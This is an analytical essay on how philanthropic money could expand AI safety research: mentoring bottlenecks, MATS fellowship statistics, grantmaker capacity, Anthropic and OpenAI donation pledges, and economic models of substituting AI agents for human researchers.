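If every senior already has as many juniors as they can handle, a funder who pays for twice as many junior posts won't get twice as many trained researchers. Some posts will stay empty, or seniors will take on too many people and teach them badly. Suppose each senior supervises four juniors instead of three, and the share who become senior falls from 50% to 37.5% because each gets less attention. Each senior still trains 1.5 new seniors (k × p), so the field grows no faster but spends a third more on junior salaries.

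Beyond this pace, more money speeds up growth only if it changes one of the four inputs or brings in seniors from other fields. Starting from the same illustrative values and using the simpler formula, single changes have these effects:

| Change | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 2.5 years |
| Four juniors per senior instead of three | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 60% of juniors become senior instead of 50% | 35% | 2.0 years |
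| Training takes three years instead of four | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 5% of seniors leave each year instead of 10% | 32.5% | 2.1 years |

Money can affect all four by paying for assistants who free up seniors' time, jobs that keep trained people in the field, computing that lets juniors run more experiments, or longer grants that make it safer for seniors to stay. Keeping seniors looks like the weakest option in the table, since growth would rise by only ten percentage points even if none of them left. But a funder who persuades a senior to stay benefits from that person's work immediately, while a new junior may need four years to replace them.

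Recruiting seniors from other fields also works quickly. If the field starts with 100 seniors and grows at 27.5% a year, it has about 396 after five years. If it also recruits ten seniors a year from elsewhere, it has about 503. The 50 recruits add 107 seniors because they train juniors who become seniors themselves. This assumes the recruits can supervise safety research from their first day. An accomplished mathematician or machine learning researcher probably can't, but may need only a year to learn the field's problems, compared with four for someone who also has to learn how to do research. Tsimerman's institute will be an early test of this kind of recruitment.

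### How scarce is supervision?

Employers say they are short of supervisors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recounts that John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, concluded that organizations accept only candidates who can do useful work with little supervision because they lack experienced researchers. The interviews also suggest that employers trust having worked with a candidate, or a recommendation from a safety researcher whose judgment they know, more than credentials or publications. Ordinary academic references help them very little because professors praise nearly all their students.

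An employer can reduce its own shortage by hiring only people who need half as much supervision, since each senior researcher can then take on twice as many. This helps the field much less, because someone had to train those people.

The interviews are weaker evidence than a survey, since Teichman summarized impressions and gave no counts. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it trains and vouches for the kind of candidate these employers want. Some large organizations did not fit the pattern. They had room to supervise more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

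MATS has had no trouble finding people who want to mentor. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 prospective mentors applied for the winter 2024–25 program and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have 80 places. A panel of 12 advisors rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some with scores between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows. For the next program, 115 people applied to mentor.

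So places at MATS were scarcer than willing mentors, and more money could probably have paid for more places. The scores don't show how many of the rejected mentor applicants would have mentored well, because MATS set its cutoffs partly to get good mentors and partly to arrive at 80 fellows. Even with 87 volunteers, MATS fell three fellows short of its target because some of the chosen mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them and it couldn't bring in enough other mentors.

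The accepted mentors had about two fellows each. The median fellow's mentor had three, which is higher because larger groups contain more of the fellows. These figures are close to the illustrative *k* of 3, but they cover a program of a few months. A researcher who is happy to take three fellows for a season, while MATS handles admissions and logistics, may not want three employees for four years.

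### More fellows than supervisors

A short fellowship takes far less supervision than a long apprenticeship. If the 2,250 or so fellows forecast for 2026 spend three months each in a program, about 560 are there at any given time, and at three per mentor they need fewer than 200 mentors. If 80% of each year's fellows then took junior posts, the field would gain 1,800 juniors a year. With four years of training each, it would eventually have 7,200 juniors at once. At three per senior, they would need 2,400 seniors, which is more than any available estimate of the field's entire staff.

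The real demand will be lower because some people complete more than one fellowship, many already have research experience, and some go on to a doctorate, where a professor outside the field supervises them. Still, the calculation shows how fellowships can expand quickly without the number of jobs after them growing as fast.

The fellowships are expanding. MATS is moving from two programs a year to three, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces its first autumn program, which lasts ten weeks. AI companies are also adding places; OpenAI, for example, has started a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with its own staff as mentors. Mentors who previously supervised nobody outside their company would raise the field's average *k*, though they may also use such programs to recruit.

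### Why so many applicants fail

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. These rates are hard to interpret as evidence that mentors are scarce, because people apply to several programs. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programs has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. The chances aren't independent, since a strong applicant does well everywhere, but a low rate at each program doesn't mean that nearly everyone gets no offers.

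*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, by contrast, describes far more applicants than programs can take. Both may be right, because a program can have hundreds of applicants and still find too few who meet its standard. The number of mentors doesn't limit intake at a program with empty places. The program's standard may be too high, or it may be failing to recognize good candidates.

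Poor selection methods probably cause part of the problem. Even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and a program that receives thousands of applications has little time for each. MATS's summer 2026 program, which had places for about 120 fellows, shows how this works in practice. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

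| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the initial screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Applied to specific mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS used a language model to score the applications and reduce the pool to a size that mentors could review. This removed 1,187 people, about 60% of those who had passed the initial screen, before any mentor's group considered them. Some of them must have been good candidates, but letting them through would mostly have changed who got in rather than how many, because the number of offers depended on the number of places. The mentors' groups ranked only 63 people who didn't receive an offer, so admitting everyone they ranked would have increased the program's size by half.

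Scarce supervision can also make employers cautious about hiring. A new hire who needs twice as much help as expected takes a place from another junior, and the senior researcher may not find this out for months. An employer with plenty of supervisors can absorb that mistake more easily. Better tests of candidates would therefore help even if the number of mentors stayed the same, because employers could hire less familiar people at lower risk. Some of the managers MATS interviewed wanted longer trials, since three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could screen four or five times as many people.

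### How many stay?

Eighty percent of earlier MATS participants went on to AI safety work, but that figure can't replace the 0.5 in the model because someone can work on AI safety without ever learning to lead research. If 80% stay and five in eight of those eventually become senior, *p* is 0.5. Nobody has followed enough people for long enough to know what fraction of those who stay become senior.

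Low response rates can also weaken the surveys behind such figures. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of 72 respondents were working on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Only 46% of the alumni responded, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer questions about it.

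MATS has advantages that other programs may lack. It attracts people who would have found safety work anyway, and employers already trust the recommendations of some of its mentors. A program that admits people with little commitment to safety may also lose more of them afterward. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites Chris Clay's count of alumni from several fellowships, which also came out at around 80%, but Clay gave reasons not to rely on it.

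Some newcomers stay in the field without finding a supervisor. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who continued their research after the main program. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But 33% were doing independent research and only two people (6%) had joined a technical safety organization, while 22% were studying for a doctorate and 17% had no job yet. These figures cover one small group soon after the program, and many of its members may have found posts later. Funders who count the independent researchers as a success should ask who is teaching them to lead a project.

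Fellowships also help people become known. In a 2025 MATS survey about how the program had helped its alumni, respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The survey was voluntary and attracted the more successful alumni, but the answers still suggest that fellowships both train people and help them get hired. The model can't separate these effects, even though training may add a researcher to the field while a reference may only affect which of two capable people gets a scarce post.

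### When German mathematics lost its professors

The effect of good mentors is usually hard to separate from the effect of good students, because good students tend to choose good mentors. German mathematics provides unusually clear evidence about the effect of mentors. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. The dismissed professors were also unusually productive, accounting for 47% of the citations to the profession's papers from the preceding years.

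*Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) uses these dismissals to study 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. It compares changes in students' results between departments that lost professors and those that didn't. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality, measured by citations, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. These effects are large, since only 24% of the students published in a leading journal and 19% became full professors.

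Waldinger's study supports the idea that experienced researchers matter for newcomers' careers, but it doesn't show that each can supervise only a few. Times Higher Education reported that he had ruled out the harm coming merely from having fewer professors per student. He concluded that countries should concentrate doctoral training in large programs at a few excellent universities. Applied to AI safety, this would favor giving the best mentors more fellows over recruiting many weaker mentors.

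Waldinger's ratio of students to faculty counted all mathematics students, most of whom would leave without a doctorate, often to teach in schools. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how many dissertations one professor could supervise well. A professor with five doctoral students instead of three might still have neglected them.

Departments also struggled to replace the people they had lost, and appointments were slow. Few suitable mathematicians were without a post, and money could not have solved that shortage. The German states also refused to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time, a problem that money could have solved.

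### Managers, peers and outsiders

Some of a supervisor's work requires no special talent for research. A research manager can help a junior researcher plan the work, notice when a project has stalled and give feedback on a draft, leaving the senior researcher to judge the ideas. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, although employers find such managers particularly hard to recruit. MATS already uses research managers, and had two full-time staff for research management in London during its spring 2024 extension.

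If managers took over a third of the time that each junior needs from a senior, the senior could supervise 4.5 juniors instead of three in the same hours. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, the field would grow by 46% a year and double in about a year and a half. This is probably the most promising way to turn money into faster training, because the field can recruit managers from laboratories and technology companies. But the benefit depends on which part of supervision is scarce. If juniors mostly lack judgment about which questions are worth asking, a manager who handles schedules and drafts saves the senior little time. Alumni in MATS's survey mentioned one-to-one support from its staff 13 times, which suggests that some found it valuable, though they mentioned a mentor's reference more often.

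Peers can teach each other many of the technical skills. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material before he helped teach a machine learning course at Redwood Research. People who have only just learned a method often explain it well. It is less clear that they can teach someone to choose a research direction, since they may not know how themselves. *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's companion study, found that the quality of the local faculty strongly affected doctoral students but not the productivity of established professors. Newcomers seem to depend on the experienced people around them, while professors can rely on co-authors elsewhere. The study didn't test what students learn from each other, so peers may still be able to do part of a mentor's work.

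Prizes for solving a published research problem could let people work without a mentor. But an experienced researcher would still have to choose the problem and check the answers, and most people can't work unpaid for months for a chance at a prize.

Experienced researchers can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened when eminent life scientists died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders who had never worked with them published much more, and the outsiders' papers were especially likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leaders. A field that grows only through apprenticeship may have the same problem, because mentors choose the newcomers and often the projects. MATS tries to counter this by accepting some lower-rated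 mentors with different research interests. Funders could also reserve some grants for people whom no established safety researcher has recommended, although they would have less evidence for judging those applicants.

Some newcomers need far less than four years. Marius Hobbhahn started doing safety research on the side in 2022, paused his doctorate in machine learning, took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. He had years of relevant training before he entered the field, so his case is stronger evidence for the value of recruiting such people than for how quickly a beginner can learn.

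### Research or training?

A future research leader takes longer than an ordinary hire to make up for the time spent on training. If each junior takes a fifth of a senior's time for four years, that adds up to 0.8 researcher-years. If half of the juniors become senior, the field uses 1.6 researcher-years to train each new senior. The new senior makes up for this time 5.6 years after the training starts, ignoring what the juniors produce during training and the chance that the new senior later quits. If a junior's work is worth a tenth of a senior's during those four years, the net time lost halves and the new senior makes up for it after 4.8 years.

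The choice therefore depends on when the senior researcher expects AGI and how soon the junior can contribute. A senior who expects AGI in three years has little reason to train a beginner in the hope that they will eventually lead research, but may still gain from taking on someone who can run experiments within a month. AI tools may change this comparison by running some of the same experiments. If AGI is ten years away, training a junior is worthwhile even if they contribute nothing during the training.

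*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argues more broadly for helping others enter the field. It claims that someone who takes a little time to persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety can nearly double their own lifetime contribution. The argument depends on how valuable the person's own research would be and on how easily others change careers. The evidence on the second point is a 2023 survey of 329 people working on global catastrophic risks or likely to do so. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organization that the team funded. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%. The team found respondents partly through organizations that do this kind of work, and some may have mentioned the funder's projects because the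 funder was asking.

Sempere and Trammell's models of recruitment don't distinguish between persuading someone to enter the field and training them. If each senior researcher can train only three juniors and already has three, another candidate either waits or takes someone else's place. In the second case, the field gains only the difference in ability between the two, which could be large for an exceptional person but is usually worth much less than a whole career of work. There is a stronger case for recruiting people who can soon supervise others, and for building programs that give existing seniors more time to supervise.

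Waldinger's results suggest that training would suffer if the best researchers left the teaching to others, because the professors with the most-cited work were also the ones whose students did best. Some excellent researchers are poor mentors, and a funder can judge this from what their former juniors went on to do. For a senior who is good at both research and mentoring, the best use of extra money is probably to free them from all other work, such as fundraising and administration, before asking them to give up research.

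Senior researchers may also have personal reasons to choose research over training others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field rewards researchers more than people in other roles, including those who lead organizations. Someone who trains five good researchers may get less recognition than someone who writes one widely read paper. Mentoring fellows partly avoids this problem, since fellows often help with the mentor's own research and a funder pays their stipends. This may be one reason so many people volunteer to mentor them. Supervising juniors in the years after a fellowship helps the mentor less at first, and the mentor's organization usually has to pay for it.

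## How fast can funders place the money?

A capable researcher with a willing supervisor can still wait months for a salary, because someone at the funder has to find the project, check it and agree on a budget. If no suitable project exists, the funder may have to persuade somebody to start one. During the wait, the money keeps earning a return, but the researcher may take another job.

### Renewals, applications and new organizations

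Coefficient Giving's grantmakers do three kinds of work, according to lukeprog. They answer applications, often helping to reshape the proposal. They renew support for existing grantees, with larger budgets for the best performers. They also look for gaps in the field, such as the need for a credible scorecard of AI companies or more independent auditors, and recruit a founder to fill each one.

Renewals usually take the least time per dollar, because the funder has seen what the grantee did with the last grant. The grantmaker "cb" wrote that some renewals go through very quickly, while others take longer because the grantmaker helps with key hires or pushes for a more ambitious plan. An application from a stranger takes more checking, often for a smaller sum. Building a new organization takes far more staff time per dollar than either, because someone has to work out what the field lacks,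 find a person who could run the project and help them get started. However, lukeprog gives no figures for how much more time this takes.

Some invented figures show how much the mix matters. Suppose one grantmaker can move $200 million a year in renewals, $60 million in response to applications or $15 million through new organizations. The table shows how many grantmakers a budget of $1 billion needs under two plans:

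| Kind of grant | Mostly renewals | Many new organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 3.0 (for $600 million) | 2.0 (for $400 million) |
| Applications | 4.2 (for $250 million) | 3.3 (for $200 million) |
| New organizations | 10.0 (for $150 million) | 26.7 (for $400 million) |
| All grantmakers | 17.2 | 32.0 |

Under the plan with mostly renewals, new organizations receive 15% of the money and take up 58% of the staff time. Shifting another $250 million to new organizations nearly doubles the staff the funder needs and reduces the amount the average grantmaker places from $58 million to $31 million. Coefficient Giving has made a similar shift because its staff now expect transformative AI sooner. To free up staff time, it closed an open call for proposals that it would have preferred to keep running.

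### How many grantmakers would it take?

The $30 million that lukeprog expected a new grantmaker to move in the first year was a minimum, and he thought more than $100 million plausible. Dividing two annual budgets by these figures gives the number of grantmakers they would need:

| Annual grants | At $30 million each | At $100 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33 | 10 |
| $10 billion | 333 | 100 |

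The whole field has about 50 full-time grantmakers, according to an estimate that Marcus Abramovitch used in his comment but considered a little low. At $30 million each, they could move $1.5 billion a year, about what philanthropists are likely to commit in 2026. Moving $10 billion a year would take nearly seven times as many grantmakers at that rate, or twice as many at the higher rate. A budget that size is plausible, since lukeprog writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

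Coefficient Giving's recent history fits the lower figure. Its technical AI safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made over $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million each. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, reported that the team had tripled in size in a year and its grants had grown from $40 million, with about the same impact per dollar. If he is right, the smaller team left good projects unfunded. But the foundation was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have produced much.

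Being short one grantmaker leaves $30 million unspent for a year, enough to fund 60 researcher-years at $500,000 each, including overhead. The field loses that much research only if there are 60 people to hire and someone has time to supervise them. If every mentor is busy, much of the money would have gone into higher salaries or unfilled posts, so the delay means far less lost research.

Grantmakers may be quicker to train than research leads. According to lukeprog, four of his colleagues joined during or soon after university, and all moved a lot of money and helped set strategy within 18 months. The foundation can take on only so many recruits this junior, though, because experienced staff have to manage them. It also turns away nearly everyone who applies. A rejected candidate posted an email in which the foundation said it had received more than 1,500 applications in its 2026 hiring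 round.

Several readers thought this bar was too high for an organization with millions of dollars unspent. When one suggested making an offer to the runner-up, lukeprog replied that the foundation sometimes does, but that managers' time is scarce and a weak hire uses a lot of it. The reader later answered that the foundation should then hire more managers. That seems right over two or three years, but new managers need time to learn the work, so hiring them would help little in the first few months.

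### Is there really a shortage?

Scott Alexander gave five examples of organizations that could absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF hires people from the AI safety community, sometimes including Alexander, as temporary grantmakers. They spend a month or two looking into applicants, then move millions of dollars based mostly on common-sense judgments about which groups are good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and that if grantmaking is too hard for this approach, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

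Besides citing the foundation's minimum expected return, the grantees' wish for other funders and the queue of renewals, lukeprog pointed out that the foundation can't re-examine every grantee's needs every few months. He added that most of the new hires' time would probably go into strategy and new organizations, while SFF, as far as he knew, only responds to applications. This explains why the foundation wants full-time staff, but it explains the queue less well. If a grantee is performing well and is waiting only because nobody has time to read its plans, a temporary grantmaker could probably review them.

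But clearing that queue might not place much of the money. Five grants of $10 million would total $50 million, 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to move in 2026. Another reader, Julia Wise, noted that the foundation had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year. And METR's founder has said that it is short of researchers rather than money.

Abramovitch doubted the shortage for a different reason. Dividing his estimate of 1,400 full-time staff by 50 grantmakers gives 28 people per grantmaker, or fewer than three organizations if organizations average ten people. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle far more than that, especially when many grants are renewals. The load is even lighter because staff at AI companies and government institutes don't need grants.

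In reply, cb argued that the useful comparison is with the people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, writing that if the ratio were one to one, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do direct work instead. He is right that the ratio can reveal an extreme imbalance, but it is of little use for judging a field that is supposed to grow quickly. A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year and is responsible for 28 existing staff has over $1 million a year for each of them. Much of that money has to pay for people who don't yet work in the field, or for computing.

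In July, Aaron Scher said the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. He wasn't sure that hiring more grantmakers was the right response, since nearly every organization thinks it needs more capacity. He thought the answer depended on whether funders can create good organizations by recruiting founders, and he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that they can. Coefficient Giving says its efforts to do this have gone well, but lukeprog's post doesn't give the number of attempts or failures. Until the foundation publishes figures like these, the case for hiring grantmakers to clear the queue is stronger than the case for hiring them to create new organizations.

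### Finding founders

A founder has to raise money, hire and manage people, and understand the problem well enough to choose what to work on. Few people can do all of this, and most of them already have good jobs. lukeprog acknowledges that founders are scarce but thinks grantmakers can find more by spending more time looking. Much of the foundation's success has come from people outside its immediate network, who are less likely to leave a vacancy at another safety organization.

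One commenter, Buhl, who had worked on starting new organizations, was more doubtful. In Buhl's experience, it is usually better to found one organization yourself than to get others to found a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and to find someone talented who isn't already doing something just as useful. If that is generally true, some grantmakers would do more good by running the projects they are trying to get others to run.

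The number of founders needed depends heavily on how much each can spend. Suppose philanthropists give $10 billion a year and want a fifth of it to go to new organizations. If a new organization can use $5 million in its first year, they need 400 founders a year, which is more than a quarter of Abramovitch's estimate of everyone working in the field. If first grants are as large as Resolution's $160 million, they need only about 13 a year, but very few people could spend that much well at a new organization. Funders with very large budgets would therefore probably run short of founders even if they had plenty of grantmakers.

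### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It priced them at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The promised donations are mostly in shares, so their value changes with the price:

| Source | Estimated value | Share price used | Earliest large donations |
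|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, 80% of their shares | $112 billion | $83 | Around May 2027 for some shares, up to November for the rest |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | About $95 | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Company's match of employees' pledges | $53 billion | About $95 | No date given |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. In October, Sataua (2026) used the price from the last private funding round to value the pledge at $79 billion in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The pledge's value grew by about 40% in less than a month because investors paid more for the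 shares, and it could fall just as fast.

The founders already have some cash from selling more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, that comes to about $1.9 billion before tax, roughly equal to the highest estimate of all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. It is unclear whether they will give any of it away soon.

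The fund's money is more certain because Anthropic has already transferred the shares, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It may also do little for independent safety research. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. The paper's main example of what the fund might support is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

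About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving staff three to one, and those pledged by newer staff one to one. Some of these shares are in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction now and choose the recipients later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts, so the money can stay there for years if donors have nobody to advise them.

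AI safety will also have to compete with causes that can spend money more easily. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent months removing obstacles to its growth. It found that recipients without mobile phones would slow it down, so it raised money to buy phones at about $15 each. No safety organization can expand that simply, so a donor who wants to give away $1 billion this year may reasonably choose cash transfers over a research field that would need several years to use the money.

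If a tenth of the founders' $112 billion goes to AI safety over ten years, funders would have to place about $1.1 billion a year. That would take 37 grantmakers, each placing $30 million a year. If half of it goes to AI safety over five years, funders would have to place $11.2 billion a year, which would take 373 grantmakers. The range is too wide for funders to plan around a single figure, but they can train grantmakers before the money arrives, because those people will be useful even if only the smaller amount comes.

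### The OpenAI Foundation and governments

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is even richer on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which shows $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and about $41 million in grants that year. Comparing the grants with the year-end assets is a little unfair, because the foundation started the year with about $14 million.

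Its giving has since grown quickly, which is evidence that a large foundation can commit money fast. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion over the following year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research in the years ahead. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

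Most of this money isn't for safety research. Zaremba wrote in his post that the resilience program was finalizing over $130 million in grants. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* lists the program's first four areas as biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on children, so model safety will get only part of the money.

Government grants for outside researchers have been much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public bodies, companies and philanthropists, and the British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI program. Governments also employ safety researchers directly, which depends on the civil service being able to hire them rather than on grantmakers.

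### Faster ways to give

Larger grants that last several years are probably the easiest improvement. Suppose a funder has 60 grantees and each review takes three weeks of staff time. Annual grants require 180 weeks of reviews a year, the work of four people. Three-year grants require 60, which frees nearly three grantmakers for other projects. But the funder reacts more slowly when something goes wrong. A project that fails at a random point keeps its funding for another six months on average under a one-year grant, and for eighteen months under a three-year grant.

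Evidence from biomedicine suggests that long grants can also improve the research itself. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives them great freedom, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. However, the two kinds of funding differed in more than length, and the institute chooses people with long records of success. The result therefore supports long grants to proven researchers more strongly than long grants to new organizations.

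Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't check grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people to check them. Hazell replied that he thought funders in the field already investigated less rigorously than they had a year earlier. Checking less can be worthwhile if it avoids a long delay. For example, if quicker checks make grants 15% worse on average and a year's delay reduces a grant's value by 20%, a quick grant now has 85% of the value of a careful grant made without delay, while a careful grant made a year late has 80%.

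In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Reviewers can therefore identify stronger projects to some extent, but funding one with a somewhat lower score is not disastrous on average. Some grants may still do real damage, which citations don't measure. One commenter thought Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. A funder could keep its slow checks for projects that might speed up dangerous AI development and approve a reading group or a small experiment within days.

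Regranting means giving a budget to people outside the foundation and letting them choose the recipients. SFF's temporary grantmakers do something close to this. They add capacity quickly and may know promising people whom a large foundation would miss. But they are more likely to fund their friends and lack some of the information a full-time grantmaker has. In a few cases, lukeprog knew something specific that made him pessimistic about a group SFF had funded. A reader suggested that he share such information with SFF, which would take very little effort.

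Peter Slattery, another reader, proposed letting many more people make very small grants and promoting those who do it well. This would train grantmakers, though it would place very little money at first. Another commenter pointed out that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. A hundred grants of $50,000 may need nearly a hundred times the paperwork of one grant of $5 million.

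Donors can also pool their money and share one expert team. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other funders, so each doesn't have to hire its own staff. But if every donor follows the same team, that team's mistakes affect the whole field, and a grantee with ten donors may lose all ten at once. Pooling also doesn't make groups that evaluate Anthropic's models independent if most of the money came from Anthropic shareholders.

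An open call finds people whom no grantmaker knows, but it also draws many weak applications. Closing one saves time but makes the funder more dependent on its own search and on recommendations. Funders in other fields often pay outside experts to read proposals part-time. Doing the same would let Coefficient Giving reopen its call without hiring as many full-time staff, although many people qualified to judge AI safety proposals work for AI companies or for organizations that want the same grants.

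## Can money buy AI research labor instead?

A funder who can't find enough researchers can pay for AI systems to do some of the research. The funder pays for computing, usually priced by how much text a model reads and writes, and doesn't have to recruit the AI system or give it four years of training. An organization that runs five AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task by itself) can run fifty next week and stop paying for them the week after without laying anyone off.

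Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, estimate that one of their automated researchers costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they pay human researchers. At those rates, an agent that runs around the clock for a year costs about $35,000, while a person who works 2,000 hours costs $300,000. The $4 covers the language model but not the processors for experiments. An agent's hour may also be worth much more or much less than a person's, so we can't tell from these prices alone how much research a dollar buys.

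A funder still needs access to good models, affordable computing, and people who can choose questions and check results. Access to models depends on the AI companies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) could not test Anthropic's strongest model in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Computing can also run short. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing has historically exceeded capacity. A safety funder can scale up in days because it is a small customer. If many large customers expanded in the same week, the companies would have to raise prices or ration access.

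### Substitutes and complements

How far AI labor can make up for a shortage of people depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [0.5 × H^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is research output, *H* is human labor and *A* is AI labor, and all three start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of H × A, the Cobb-Douglas function that Sempere and Trammell used for money and people. With human labor fixed at 1, output is:

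| AI labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |

At σ = 0.5, people and AI systems are complements, and the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5/H + 0.5/A). As *A* grows, 0.5/A approaches zero and output approaches 2 × H. Adding computing can't raise output above that ceiling, but doubling the number of researchers doubles the ceiling, from 2 to 4 if H starts at 1. At σ = 2, people and AI systems are substitutes and output has no ceiling.

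In this formula, researchers add more output when AI labor is plentiful. At σ = 0.5, doubling the human team adds 0.33 units of output when *A* is 1 and 1.52 units when *A* is 10. Even at σ = 2, the gain rises from 0.46 to 0.91. The best way to divide a budget, however, depends heavily on the elasticity. If a unit of AI labor costs a tenth as much as a unit of human labor, output is highest when the funder spends 76% of the budget on people at σ = 0.5, 50% at σ = 1, and only 9% at σ = 2.

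The ceiling can rise as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 model of AI research, divides research into tasks that only humans can do and tasks that AI can do, and treats the tasks as complements. In the model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of computing and also reduces the share of human-only tasks. In the example above, a tenfold efficiency gain takes *A* from 10 to 100 and raises output from 1.82 to 1.98. If AI instead takes over some human tasks, so that the weight on human labor falls from 0.5 to 0.25, output rises to 3.08 and the ceiling doubles to 4. When people are the bottleneck, a funder therefore gains more from AI that can take over human tasks than from AI that does its existing tasks at lower cost.

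### What AI companies' purchases suggest

Nobody seems to have measured σ for AI safety research. The nearest estimates come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more computing per employee when pay rises relative to the price of computing. The regression is

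ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where *K* is research computing, *H* is staff, *w* is pay and *r* is the price of computing. The estimate for σ is 2.58, so a 1% rise in relative pay goes with about 2.6% more computing per employee. That makes the two strong substitutes.

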